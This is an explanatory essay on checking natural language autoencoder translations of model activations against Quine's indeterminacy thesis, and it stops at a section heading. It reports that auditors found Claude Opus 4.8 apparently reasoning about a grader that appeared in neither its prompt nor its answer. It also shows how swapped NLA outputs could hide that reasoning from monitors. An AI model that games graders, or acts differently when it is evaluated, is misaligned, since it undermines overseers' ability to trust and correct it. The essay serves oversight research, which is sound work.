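# Can translations of a neural network's internal messages be verified as correct?

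## What is being translated, and what a correct translation would be

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, and one branch of it tries to put a network's internal states into ordinary language. These states are numbers. Engineers choose the arithmetic and the training procedure, and training sets the values, but nobody assigns the values meanings. Since 2017 researchers have built several tools that take some of these numbers and return English, and AI companies now use them to audit models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports one such use from the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a language model made by Anthropic. Researchers found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned grading. Anyone who acts on such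 a reading has to trust that the English correctly translates the numbers.

### Activations and messages

A language model takes in text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a stack of layers. At each token position, it keeps a list of numbers that every layer reads and updates. The largest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 48 layers and keeps 1,600 numbers per position. An activation is the list of numbers a network holds at one layer and one position while it processes an input. The target network is the network whose activations someone wants to translate.

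The first and last layers are easy to interpret. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Claude models, the list at the first layer holds little more than the identity of the current token. At the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the list into a score for every token that could come next. The middle layers hold intermediate results, which can include things that appear in neither the input nor the output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example. Claude completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but researchers found a pattern for it in the activations partway through the layers. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6.

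Activations stay inside one network, but researchers have also tried to translate the vectors, or lists of numbers, that one network sends to another. In emergent communication, they train agents on a task that requires coordination, give them a channel, and let training determine what they send through it. The setup descends from the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games, in which a speaker sees the state of the world and sends a signal, a listener acts on the signal, and both earn a reward if the action suits the state. On Lewis's account, the pair's convention determines what a signal means.

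*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) describes a driving game in which two cars must cross an intersection without colliding, and neither can see the other. At every step, each car receives an observation, its own memory from the previous step, and a vector from the other car. It then produces an action, a new memory and a new vector to send. Because the messages consist of real numbers, training can trace the receiver's errors back through the channel and adjust the sender. Successful cars might be reporting their exact coordinates at every step, or only announcing when they enter and leave the intersection. A listener could immediately tell which if the messages were in English, but can't tell by reading the vectors. Andreas and colleagues called this artificial language "neuralese".

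### The main decoders

A decoder is any method that turns an activation or a learned message into text, and that text is the translation. Decoders differ considerably in how much they can express and in who chooses the topic.

The logit lens, which needs no training, treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer. It uses the network's own final step to convert the activation into token scores, then lists the highest-scoring tokens. In GPT-2, these tokens are often nonsense in early layers and increasingly resemble guesses at the next word in later layers. The Jacobian lens, a 2026 refinement that produced the "spider" result, first corrects for how representations change between layers. Both lenses output only single tokens, so a reader has to infer any full sentence from them.

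A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a single fact, which they choose in advance, from a network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a network that rates the sentiment of a text, and a probe that uses the network's activations to predict whether a word is a noun or a verb.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations placed in its prompt. In the version described in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the prompt contains placeholder marks where the activations go, then a question in plain English, such as "Is the sentiment positive?" The oracle is trained on questions with known answers, but a user can then ask it anything.

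A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) pairs two models: a verbalizer writes a text from an activation, and a reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Training rewards a close match between the rebuilt activation and the original. The texts are fluent, several short paragraphs long, and partly wrong. For a rhyming couplet about a rabbit, the verbalizer described humorous animal verse and a rhyme on "rabbit". It also produced a confabulation, a fluent but false claim about what it describes, by quoting the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was nowhere in the prompt.

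Andreas and colleagues translated messages between agents by matching each message vector with a short phrase that human players used in the same game.

### Four meanings of "correct"

People who ask whether a translation is correct may have any of four things in mind.

- **Identification:** the text picks out the right activation, so that a reader could match the two among many candidates, or a model could rebuild the activation from the text.
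- **Truth of the input:** what the text asserts about the words the network was reading is so.
- **Encoding:** the text states what information the activation carries.
- **Use:** the text states what the network does with that information.

The spider prompt shows how these standards can differ. Suppose a decoder returned "a question about how many legs an animal has". That is true of the input, but it would fit a question about horses equally well, so it fails to identify the activation. It also omits the spider, the one thing in the activation that a reader could not have got from the prompt. A second candidate, "a nursery rhyme about a spider's eight legs", is false of the input, which contains no nursery rhyme, yet its mention of a spider's legs might well be enough to pick out the right activation from many others. A third, "spider: the network is deciding whether the topic will frighten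 the reader", names the encoded animal but gives it a made-up use. The swap with "ant" suggests that the activation instead supplies the animal whose legs the network goes on to count.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress the difference between identifying what a representation refers to and explaining how the network uses it. In their example, a network is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and answers by way of an internal representation of Texas. Both "the Lone Star State" and "the state where Dallas is" pick out Texas, but only the second phrase shows how Texas came into the computation.

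Encoding and use are easier to confuse, but networks often don't use information they encode. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network on data where one linguistic property never varied, so tracking it could not help with the task. A probe could still learn to read the property from the activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result in human vision. Researchers could decode a seen object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people then categorized the object.

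Anthropic found the same split between what a pattern represents and whether the network relies on it, this time within a single model. Its researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked Claude to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was a fair translation of the original pattern in both tasks, but adding "and the network is relying on this" would have been correct only for the author question. The continuation evidently drew on knowledge of the language held in some other form.

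Both "encoded" and "used" are imprecise. Whether information counts as encoded depends on how much processing is allowed to extract it. *Use and usability* (2026) observes that, with a sufficiently complicated decoder, one could claim that the retina represents the identity of objects, much as an encrypted file represents its contents for whoever holds the key. Neuroscientists often require that one further simple step of processing be enough to extract the information. This convention is sensible, but it is still a choice, and a translation that is correct under a looser standard could be wrong under this one. As for use, Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. If changing part of a network changes its behaviour, that part is relevant to that behaviour, but several accounts of what the part does may predict the same change.

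Researchers also use "faithful" in different senses, so a translation could be faithful in one sense but not in another. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), a study of how to test NLA texts, applies "faithfulness" to single claims about an activation and explicitly excludes whether a text describes the network's later computation. Šekrst and Geld call an explanation faithful only if it gives the role that a state actually plays in producing the output.

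### Three kinds of claim

A translation usually makes several claims at once, and different evidence is relevant to each. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) sorts these claims by what would settle them.

An input-level claim can be checked using only the text given to the network. For example, anyone can check the claim "The user asks about trademark compliance" by reading the conversation. A state-level claim can be checked using the activation itself. A process-level claim is about what the network computes, plans or intends, and the input text is not enough to check it. Most of what auditors want to know is process-level, including the suspicion that Claude Opus 4.8 was reasoning about a grader.

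Denamganaï makes the idea of "settling" exact. Take a forward pass π, meaning one run of a network: its weights (the values that training set), its input and the computation that follows. Let A(π) be the set of all claims true of that run. The activation *h* then settles the claims that hold in every run that could have produced it:

Aₕ(*h*) = ⋂ { A(π′) : π′ produces *h* }

An input-level claim may fall outside this set, because an activation need not preserve every detail of its input. If a conversation about trademarks and one about copyright produced exactly the same activation, nobody could tell from the activation which topic the user had raised. Activations are worth reading for the claims inside the set that cannot be determined from the input alone.

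What the definition implies depends on which runs it includes. If the weights can be anything, a different network could produce the same activation for unrelated reasons, and hardly any interesting claim would be true of every run. If the weights must be those of the target network, the definition includes only runs whose inputs produce exactly this activation. If there were only one such input, the activation would determine everything about the run, including facts that no decoder could extract. The formula is compatible with both readings. In practice, people who discuss what an activation determines have the target network in mind, and want something that a reader could actually recover.

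Two experiments illustrate the difference between input-level and process-level claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed a model about thirty multiple-choice questions with a black square beside one option in each. The square marked either the right answer throughout or a wrong answer throughout, and they tested whether NLA texts reported which. This is an input-level claim, because it can be checked by reading the questions. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, thirty questions with the square on the right answer and then a final one with the square on a wrong answer. When the model got the final question wrong, they asked whether the square was the cause, which is a process-level claim. Rereading the questions could not settle this, so they removed the square, ran the model again and checked whether its answer changed.

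Identification is a property of the text as a whole, not of any one of these kinds, and a text can have it even if several of its claims are false.

### The missing checks

Someone who doubts a translation from Finnish can ask a person who speaks both languages, or compare texts that already exist in both. Andreas and colleagues note that neuralese has no bilingual speakers and no natural source of parallel text. Simply pairing the messages that people and agents send in the same situation would not help. A human driver nearing the intersection might announce a turn where a trained agent transmits its position, and treating the two messages as equivalent would produce a wrong translation.

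Every activation in a language model comes with the input that produced it, but the input is only the activation's source, not a translation of it, so these pairs can't serve as parallel text. The input can show that a white jacket in a translation was invented, but it can't confirm "spider". *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's public introduction to the method, says that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can directly check whether an explanation of it is accurate. It also says that false details about the context are easy to catch, while the same kind of error in claims about the model's reasoning is harder to verify.

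NLAs and activation oracles can be seen as attempts to create the missing bilingual speaker. Researchers take a copy of the target network, which already computes with these activations and writes English, and train it to translate the activations into English. This produces an interpreter, but not a second, independent one to check its translations against.

An activation or a message might have one correct translation, or it might have several incompatible ones that are equally good, as the philosopher W. V. Quine argued for human languages. Even if only one is correct, there may be no way to show which.

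## Quine's argument that the evidence leaves rival translations standing

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that no translation between human languages is uniquely correct. Two linguists could each write a complete manual for translating a foreign language into English. Both manuals could fit everything the speakers say and do, and everything they would say and do in any other situation. Yet the manuals could translate the same foreign sentence into two English sentences that nobody would accept as equivalent.

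*On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* (2005) divides this thesis into the claim that conflicting translations can fit all the observable data and the claim that there is no fact of the matter about which is right. One can accept the first claim and reject the second, and much of the debate is about whether Quine can argue from the first to the second.

Quine's rival translations differ more drastically than "big" and "large" do. According to Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, each rival translation manual works on its own, but a translator can't alternate between them because the combination would generally fail to fit the facts.

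### Radical translation

Radical translation means translating the language of a people outsiders have never contacted, without interpreters, dictionaries or related languages. The linguist can observe only the speakers' behavior and what happens around them. Field linguists rarely start with so little, because somebody can usually interpret through a third language, but Quine wanted to see how much this evidence alone would support.

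A rabbit runs by, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. Waiting for the speaker to say more is a poor way to test that guess. Suppose the language has three sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". The speaker volunteers only one at a time, so the linguist would never learn that the speaker would have agreed to "Animal" every time he said "Rabbit". The linguist has to propose sentences, asking "Gavagai?" in many situations and seeing whether the speaker agrees.

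This requires knowing the local words for yes and no. If the speaker's usual answers are "Evet" and "Yok", the linguist can repeat the speaker's remarks back to him and note which answer comes more often. People mostly agree with what they have just said, so that answer is probably "yes". If later work goes badly, the linguist may have to revise this guess.

Quine used assent and dissent to define a substitute for meaning that requires no access to anyone's thoughts. A stimulation is a pattern of input to the senses over a short period, such as the light reaching the eyes. Quine used stimulations instead of rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would draw the same answer. The stimulus meaning of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, consists of two sets, the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it and those that would prompt the speaker to dissent.

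In Quine's sense, a stimulation *s* prompts a speaker's assent to a sentence if there is some stimulation *s′* after which he would dissent, and *s*, coming next, would change his answer to assent. Without this condition, irrelevant sights would count as prompting assent. Someone who knows that a friend is away tracking a giraffe will assent all day to a sentence that says so, whatever he sees, though none of those sights prompted his answer.

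Even "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" match only approximately. If a local fly lived near rabbits, speakers who saw it beside a half-hidden animal would say "Gavagai", but a linguist who didn't know about the fly would not say "Rabbit". Quine saw no principled way to separate what people know about a word from what they know about the thing, so his linguist settles for a close match. The match is closest for observation sentences, on which nearly all speakers agree when they receive the same stimulation. "Red" is a good example and "Rabbit" a fairly good one. "Bachelor" is a bad one, because people judge it by what they know of a man's life and hardly at all by how he looks.

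With these methods, the linguist can translate observation sentences and identify simple logical words. A word for "not", for instance, turns sentences that a speaker accepts into sentences he rejects. The linguist can also recognize sentences that speakers accept whatever happens, and can tell when two sentences have the same stimulus meaning for one speaker, even without being able to translate either.

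Everything else depends on what Quine called analytical hypotheses. The linguist cuts sentences into recurring pieces, treats the pieces as words, and pairs them with English words and grammatical devices. The resulting dictionary and grammar provide translations for an unlimited number of sentences, and most of these translations cannot be checked independently.

For example, the word "gavagai" might apply to whole rabbits, to undetached parts of rabbits, or to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. Wherever one of these is present, so are the others, so anyone who points at one points at all of them. Asking the speaker a follow-up question doesn't settle which is meant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a test in which the linguist points to a rabbit's ear and then its foot, and asks whether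 this gavagai is the same as that one. Because an ear and a foot are different parts, a "yes" would exclude rabbit parts, but only if the linguist has correctly translated the local expression used for "is the same as". If that expression means "is part of the same rabbit as", a speaker who was talking about parts would also say yes.

### Proxy functions

A rabbit part is at least in the same place as a rabbit, but in "Ontological Relativity" (1968) and later work, Quine generalized the problem with proxy functions, which can replace the objects people seem to be talking about with entirely unrelated ones. A proxy function is a rule that assigns each object exactly one object as its proxy, with no two objects sharing a proxy. The translator takes each name to refer to the proxy of its usual object, and each predicate to apply to the proxies of the things it usually applies to.

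Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, uses a function that sends London to Mount Everest, Mount Everest to the Moon, and the Moon to London. In a world that contains only these three objects, and where only London is foggy, "is foggy" applies to London on the ordinary reading and to Everest on the proxy reading. "Is higher than" ordinarily holds of three pairs: Moon and Everest, Moon and London, Everest and London. On the proxy reading it holds of London and Moon, London and Everest, Moon and Everest.

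| Sentence | Ordinary reading | Proxy reading | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| London is foggy | London is in {London} | Everest is in {Everest} | True |
| Everest is foggy | Everest is in {London} | the Moon is in {Everest} | False |
| The Moon is foggy | the Moon is in {London} | London is in {Everest} | False |
| Everest is higher than London | (Everest, London) is among the ordinary pairs | (Moon, Everest) is among the proxy pairs | True |
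| London is higher than the Moon | (London, Moon) is not among the ordinary pairs | (Everest, London) is not among the proxy pairs | False |

The same thing happens with every other sentence that uses these words. Write *f* for the proxy function and *f*[*F*] for the set of proxies of the things in *F*. Because no two objects share a proxy,

*a* is in *F* exactly when *f*(*a*) is in *f*[*F*],

and likewise for pairs. The truth of a sentence built with "not" or "and" depends only on the truth of its parts, so these compounds keep their truth values. "Something is foggy" keeps its value because a set has members exactly when the set of their proxies does. "Everything is foggy" keeps its value because the three proxies are the same three objects in a different order.

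On the proxy reading, "is foggy" means "is the proxy of something foggy". This is true of Everest, London's proxy, whenever London has fog, so the speaker is not wrong about the weather on Everest. A lecture handout, *Ontological relativity II* (2019), gives a stranger case, in which the proxy of each object is the whole world apart from that object. "Harry" then refers to everything except Harry, and "Harry is tall" is still true.

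### Words and whole sentences

The gavagai and proxy examples concern what individual words refer to. Quine called this the inscrutability of reference and distinguished it from the indeterminacy of translation, which concerns whole sentences. Quine (1970), in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, complained that readers had taken "gavagai" for the foundation of his thesis and were trying to refute the thesis by solving the example. "Rabbit", "Rabbit stage" and "Undetached rabbit part" are all good translations of "Gavagai" as a complete sentence, because they have the same stimulus meaning.

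Japanese provides a real example. To count five oxen, a Japanese speaker uses a numeral, a short word for counting animals, and a noun. A translator can treat the short word as part of the numeral, so that the noun means "ox", or attach it to the noun, which then works like "cattle" in "five head of cattle". The noun refers to different things in these two analyses, but the whole phrase still means five oxen.

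However, differences in reference can change whether a sentence is true. The philosopher Gilbert Harman pointed out that mathematicians have two standard ways to define numbers as sets. In John von Neumann's definition, 5 is the set of all smaller numbers, so "3 is a member of 5" is true. In Ernst Zermelo's, 4 is the only member of 5, so the sentence is false. The example is limited, as Quine acknowledged, because the sentence is nonsense unless one has already decided to treat numbers as sets. He called this way of arguing, from the reference of words up to whole sentences, "pressing from below".

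Quine's main argument starts from the widely accepted view that two physical theories, A and B, could contradict each other and still fit all possible observations. Suppose a linguist who believes A meets a foreign physicist and translates all of his observation sentences. The linguist then has to decide what the physicist's theoretical sentences mean, but the translated observation sentences are compatible with both A and B. If one theory were much easier to read into the physicist's words, the linguist would choose it for simplicity. But both might require about the same amount of awkward paraphrase, in different places. New experiments would not help, because A and B predict the same results. Asking the physicist about his theory would not help either, because he would answer in his own language and the linguist could interpret the answers either way.

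How much of translation is indeterminate depends on how much of science one thinks observation leaves open. Someone who thinks it leaves open only the most speculative physics has to accept indeterminacy only for talk about such physics. Quine thought it also left open ordinary claims about ordinary bodies. The Internet Encyclopedia also reports that he later came close to giving up the claim that such rival theories contradict each other, and treated them as compatible. This weakens the argument somewhat, since a linguist who attributes B instead of A may then be giving the foreigner different beliefs, but none that conflict with A.

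### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Underdetermination means that the available evidence fits several theories, one of which may still be true. Translation is indeterminate if even all possible evidence fits several translations and no further fact makes one of them correct. Julius Caesar had either an odd or an even number of hairs when he died, though nobody will ever know which. But if two spacecraft pass each other in empty space, modern physics recognizes no fact about which of them is really at rest, so better telescopes couldn't settle the question.

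Translation differs from physics in more than the amount of evidence. Quine thought that even all possible observations underdetermine physics, but he still held that there is a fact about what the physical world is like. In *Indeterminacy of Translation Again*, Quine (1987) wrote that the facts of nature go beyond all possible observation, whereas traditional theories of meaning go beyond the facts of language. If two translators disagree and nothing in the speakers' behaviour could bear on the disagreement, there is no fact that makes either of them right or wrong.

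Quine also gave a version of the argument for people who don't share his realism about nature. Someone who chooses one of the many theories that fit all possible observations has settled what exists, at least from their own point of view, but not how to translate the foreigner. In the example above, the linguist believes A but can still translate the foreigner as believing B. Translation therefore leaves a choice open even after a physical theory has been chosen.

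When two decoders of activations give conflicting accounts of what a model was doing, one may therefore be right even if no existing experiment can show which. To show that the translation is indeterminate and neither account is right, someone would have to show that no possible fact about the network favours one over the other.

### The argument and its critics

Quine's argument combines a claim about evidence with a claim about what exists:

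1. The only evidence for what words mean is how people use them in circumstances that others can observe.
2. Two manuals can fit all of this behaviour, actual and possible, and still give translations of many sentences that are not equivalent.
3. The remaining physical facts do not favour either manual.
4. There is no real difference in any subject without some physical difference.
5. Therefore, no fact makes one manual correct and the other incorrect.

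John Searle attacked premise 1 in 1987. He argued that if observable behaviour is the only evidence, the problem applies to our own language as well as to unfamiliar ones, and it must be indeterminate whether an English speaker who says "rabbit" means rabbits or rabbit parts. But she knows which she means, and doesn't learn it by observing her own behaviour. Searle and others therefore treated the conclusion that meaning is indeterminate as a reason to reject premise 1.

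Quine accepted that the indeterminacy extends to one's own language. In *Word and Object* he wrote that a perverse and ingenious person could reinterpret a compatriot's words and credit him with unheard-of beliefs, without contradicting anything the compatriot would ever say. But Quine denied that this reduces behaviourism to absurdity. Everyone learns language by watching what other people say and having their own attempts corrected. What goes on in a person's mind between these public checks doesn't affect whether she has mastered the language.

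This reply explains how people learn to speak, but it does not show that their resulting understanding contains only what their teachers could observe. Two students can pass all the same exams and still understand the subject differently. Searle's appeal to self-knowledge also has limits, and it helps little with activations, because there is no speaker who could report what she meant by them.

Part of the case for premise 2 is that translating "gavagai" as "rabbit part" fits speakers' behaviour as well as translating it as "rabbit" does. Gareth Evans objected to this in 1975 by appealing to predication, or how words combine to describe things. If "gavagai" applied to rabbit parts, speakers looking at a brown rabbit with one white foot should accept their phrase for "white gavagai", because they can see a white rabbit part. If they reject it, and accept it only for rabbits that are white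 all over, they seem to be describing whole rabbits.

Quine had answered similar proposals five years earlier, saying that such tests can at most hint at which set of hypotheses about pronouns, plurals and identity will work out most naturally. To keep translating "gavagai" as "rabbit part", a translator can take the local word for "white" to mean "part of a white animal" when it goes with "gavagai". The word also has to work for snow and clouds, so the manual needs a more complicated rule. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard defended Quine on this point, arguing that a translator can always find some alternative and that, even if it is odd, nothing prevents the speakers from having odd beliefs. Evans's objection is strongest if a translation should explain how speakers understand new combinations of words, and weaker if the translation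 only has to match what they say, which was all Quine asked.

Reynolds argues that proxy translations fail even Quine's own test. If someone became convinced that Mount Everest did not exist, she would still agree that London is foggy, but would no longer agree that Everest is the proxy of something foggy. The two sentences have the same truth value, but different evidence would lead her to accept them. One can repair the proxy function by making London's proxy Everest if Everest exists and London itself if not. Reynolds replies that the translations would still support different inferences, because the proxy version mentions another object. Quine counted inferential connections as evidence, so the ordinary translation fits the evidence better.

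It is also unclear what a manual has to fit. Quine counted smooth conversation and successful negotiation as signs of a good manual. But Bostrom imagines a program that translates German perfectly except that it begins every English sentence with "It is not the case that". The program would be very useful, because users could delete the phrase, but all of its translations would be wrong. Quine also said that translators should avoid overcomplicating the grammar and avoid attributing absurd beliefs to speakers, a rule that Donald Davidson and David Lewis later developed under the name of charity. Quine did not say how to weigh these aims against each other. Bostrom concludes that the indeterminacy thesis is as vague as this account of the evidence, and that indeterminacy is a matter of degree, probably not a very high one.

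In 1968, Noam Chomsky objected to premise 3, the step from evidence to facts. He agreed that different theories can always fit the same data, but argued that this is true of every science, and nobody concludes from it that there are no facts about tables and trees. On his view, linguists should be in the same position as physicists, who might choose the wrong theory even though there is a right one.

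Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the distinction between underdetermination and indeterminacy. Evidence underdetermines theories of language, as it does theories in physics. But even after someone has settled on a theory of nature, which gives the question about tables and trees an answer, the question about translation still has none.

This is persuasive only if a full theory of nature contains nothing that would settle what people mean. Chomsky thought that linguistics studies real structures in the mind. If he was right, a complete theory of nature would describe those structures, and some of them might favour one translation. Robert Kirk argued in 1986 that rival physical theories produce indeterminacy only if the match between observation sentences is the only fact that bears on translation. Anyone who grants that it is the only such fact has already granted indeterminacy, so the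 rival theories add nothing. Both objections show that much of the argument rests on premise 3, for which Quine offered the least support.

### When the translator can look inside

Quine wrote in *Word and Object* that looking inside the speaker's head would be inappropriate for his linguist even if it were feasible, because the linguist wants to learn the usage that a community shares, whatever the peculiarities of one person's nerves. This reason does not apply to someone translating activations, because Anthropic's auditors want to know about one particular network, including its peculiarities.

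However, Quine warned against treating a speaker as a black box whose hidden contents would settle what their words mean. He accepted that every genuine difference between mental states might have its own physical mechanism, but he doubted that there is a mechanism for every distinction people can draw in words, such as the one between believing A and believing B. The Internet Encyclopedia quotes him as saying that the indeterminacy of translation "withstands even … the whole truth about nature". That truth would include a complete record of a network's weights and activations.

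He gave a similar answer to people who thought that a bilingual speaker must know the right translations. He allowed that some state of the bilingual's nerves might link each foreign sentence with an English one. But that would be the bilingual's private manual, and another bilingual could have an incompatible one while speaking both languages exactly the same way. The same applies to a verbalizer, which is a kind of artificial bilingual. Its weights could show how it turns activations into English, but not that its way is the right one.

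Looking inside a network does provide evidence that Quine's linguist lacked, and this evidence can reduce the number of candidate translations. Claude might answer "8" to the question about the web-spinning animal because it learned that response to those words, or because it identifies a spider and then retrieves the number of its legs. The answer alone fits both explanations, but swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model gives strong evidence for the second.

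The same experiment does not exclude the reading "undetached spider part". Someone who prefers it can say that the network retrieves the number of legs of whatever animal the part belongs to, and that the researchers substituted an ant part. Every such swap would have the same result under either reading. Rejecting this one therefore requires a reason other than fit with the results, such as Lewis's view that some properties are more natural candidates for meaning than others.

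Quine was not worried by such remaining differences between translations. He wrote that a good translation manual fits every checkpoint, and that what never surfaces at a checkpoint can do no harm. This seems right for the difference between spiders and spider parts, since no auditor's decision would depend on it. But if two translations agree on everything a model writes and disagree on whether it was reasoning about a grader, an auditor needs to know which is right, and can look for checkpoints inside the network as well as in its answers.

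## Why recovering the activation does not show that the words are right

An NLA's reconstructor turns the verbalizer's text back into an activation, and anyone can measure how close the result is to the original without human judges or labelled data. Text that carried no information about the activation would fail this test. But the test compares only the activations, so it doesn't show whether the text is true, which is what an auditor wants to know.

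### How researchers train an NLA

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target network. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation inserted at one position in place of a word. The reconstructor stops at the layer the activation came from. It processes the description, and a learned linear formula then turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

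Write *h* for an activation, V for the verbalizer, R for the reconstructor and *z* for a text that V writes from *h*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 and train both models to reduce the loss

L = E ‖*h* − R(*z*)‖²

Here ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two vectors, and E means the average over many activations and over the texts that V might write for each. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

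FVE = 1 − L / E ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h̄* is the average activation. Guessing the average every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average produced a loss of 0.5 and the NLA's loss were 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. At each step it receives the verbalizer's texts as inputs, and training adjusts its weights slightly to bring its predictions closer to the original activations.

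The verbalizer can't learn this way because a text is a series of separate word choices, and training can't trace the receiver's errors back through them as it can when agents send each other vectors. The researchers therefore use reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several texts for the same activation, each text receives a reward of −‖*h* − R(*z*)‖², and training makes the texts that score better than the rest of their group more likely. Bazzani and Mossing, who used the same method for Qwen3-8B, generated eight texts for each of 256 activations at every step. Both models update at the same time, but within each step the reconstructor stays fixed while it scores the texts.

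This procedure does not require the texts to be readable. A fresh copy of the target network has never been given an activation in place of a word, so at first it writes nonsense. In some of Anthropic's early runs, the texts became garbled while the FVE rose.

To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. One passage about Korean history stops mid-word, at "Annals of the Jos", and Claude's summary includes the need to complete the name of the dynasty. The verbalizer then learns to produce these summaries from the activations at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.

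Claude reads the passage and imagines what a network would be thinking at that point, without ever seeing an activation. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

The warm start typically brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and joint training then raises it to 0.6–0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen H100 GPUs.

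During joint training, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from the style it learned in the warm start. As Šekrst and Geld explain, this penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the verbalizer's probabilities for the next token move away from those it gave after the warm start. At the end of training, the verbalizer still writes short paragraphs like those in Claude's summaries, although its writing steadily gets worse along the way.

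### Swapping the words leaves the score unchanged

Denamganaï proved that no reconstruction score can show whether an NLA uses words in their ordinary sense. The proof uses a relabelling, a rule σ that replaces every text with another text and never gives two texts the same replacement. Suppose an engineer changes the verbalizer so that it writes σ(*z*) wherever it would have written *z*, and changes the reconstructor so that it reverses the replacement before doing anything else. For every activation,

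R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(*h*)))) = R(V(*h*))

The two changes cancel, so the rebuilt activation is exactly the same as before. Any score that depends only on the original and rebuilt activations, including the loss and the FVE, also stays the same.

Suppose there are only two activations and two sentences. The network produces (1, 0) when it is computing the answer to a question, and (0, 1) when it is computing what a grader wants to see.

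| Activation | Original text | Relabelled text | Rebuilt activation in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | "It is working out the answer" | "It is working out what the grader wants" | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | "It is working out what the grader wants" | "It is working out the answer" | (0, 1) |

Both NLAs have a loss of zero. The average activation is (½, ½), which lies at a squared distance of ½ from each of the two activations, so the FVE is 1 − 0/½ = 1 for both NLAs. An auditor who believed the original NLA's sentences would always be right, but one who believed the relabelled NLA's sentences would clear the network whenever it was thinking about the grader and accuse it whenever it wasn't. The same problem arises when reconstruction is imperfect, because if the original NLA had an FVE of 0.7, so would the relabelled one.

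Denamganaï's second result concerns the person reading the texts. Let J_M(V) be how well a reader M tells true accounts of the network from false ones using V's texts. Let M∘σ be a reader who responds to any text *z* as M would respond to σ(*z*). Then

J_M(σ∘V) = J_{M∘σ}(V)

This follows almost directly from the definitions. Given the relabelled text σ(*z*), M ranks the candidate accounts as M∘σ ranks them given *z*, so the two readers succeed equally often. In the miniature case, an auditor with the relabelled NLA does as badly as one with the original NLA who thinks "answer" means "grader" and "grader" means "answer". The texts' usefulness depends on whether the reader and the NLA share a convention, and the reconstruction score contains no information about that. If a coin toss decided whether to swap the two sentences, the auditor would be right half the time on average, which is no better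 than guessing.

So even the highest reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that a reader will learn anything true. The proof doesn't show that training often produces swapped words, and Denamganaï accepts that, among the NLAs people actually train, those that reconstruct better might well be more readable too.

The drift penalty also gives a reason to expect training to avoid a wholesale swap because, unlike the reconstruction score, it depends on the words. If the verbalizer exchanged "answer" and "grader" after the warm start, it would write sentences to which it had previously assigned low probability for those activations, and the penalty would increase. So the warm start and the penalty, rather than the reconstruction score, keep the English ordinary.

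However, they can only preserve the conventions from the warm start, which came from Claude's guesses. Claude's guesses should mostly be good for input-level claims, since it had the passage in front of it. For process-level claims, such as whether a network is thinking about a grader, Claude could only judge what seemed plausible. Reconstruction does little to correct a bad start. When other researchers started an NLA from implausible texts, it ended with nearly the same score as a normal one.

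### Relabelling and proxy functions

The proof resembles Quine's argument from proxy functions. Quine swaps objects one for one and reinterprets the predicates to match, so every sentence keeps its truth value. A relabelling likewise swaps texts one for one, and because the reconstructor is adjusted to match, the reconstruction of each activation stays the same.

A proxy reading shifts the meanings of all words together, for all speakers, so nobody says anything false as a result. A relabelling, by contrast, changes only how the NLA uses words. The auditor still uses "grader" to mean a grader, so the swapped sentence is false in the auditor's language.

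This makes the relabelled NLA an example of underdetermination. The reconstruction score fits both NLAs, but there is still a fact about which of them uses English correctly, and other evidence can reveal it. If an NLA had swapped "trademark" and "copyright", anyone could catch the swap by reading a few of the conversations it described. Swapped claims about graders would be just as false but harder to catch, because the conversation might not settle them. Quine's problem would return only if we also relabelled the auditor's English. The auditor would then understand the swapped sentences correctly, so there would be no mistake to find.

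### Whether private codes occur

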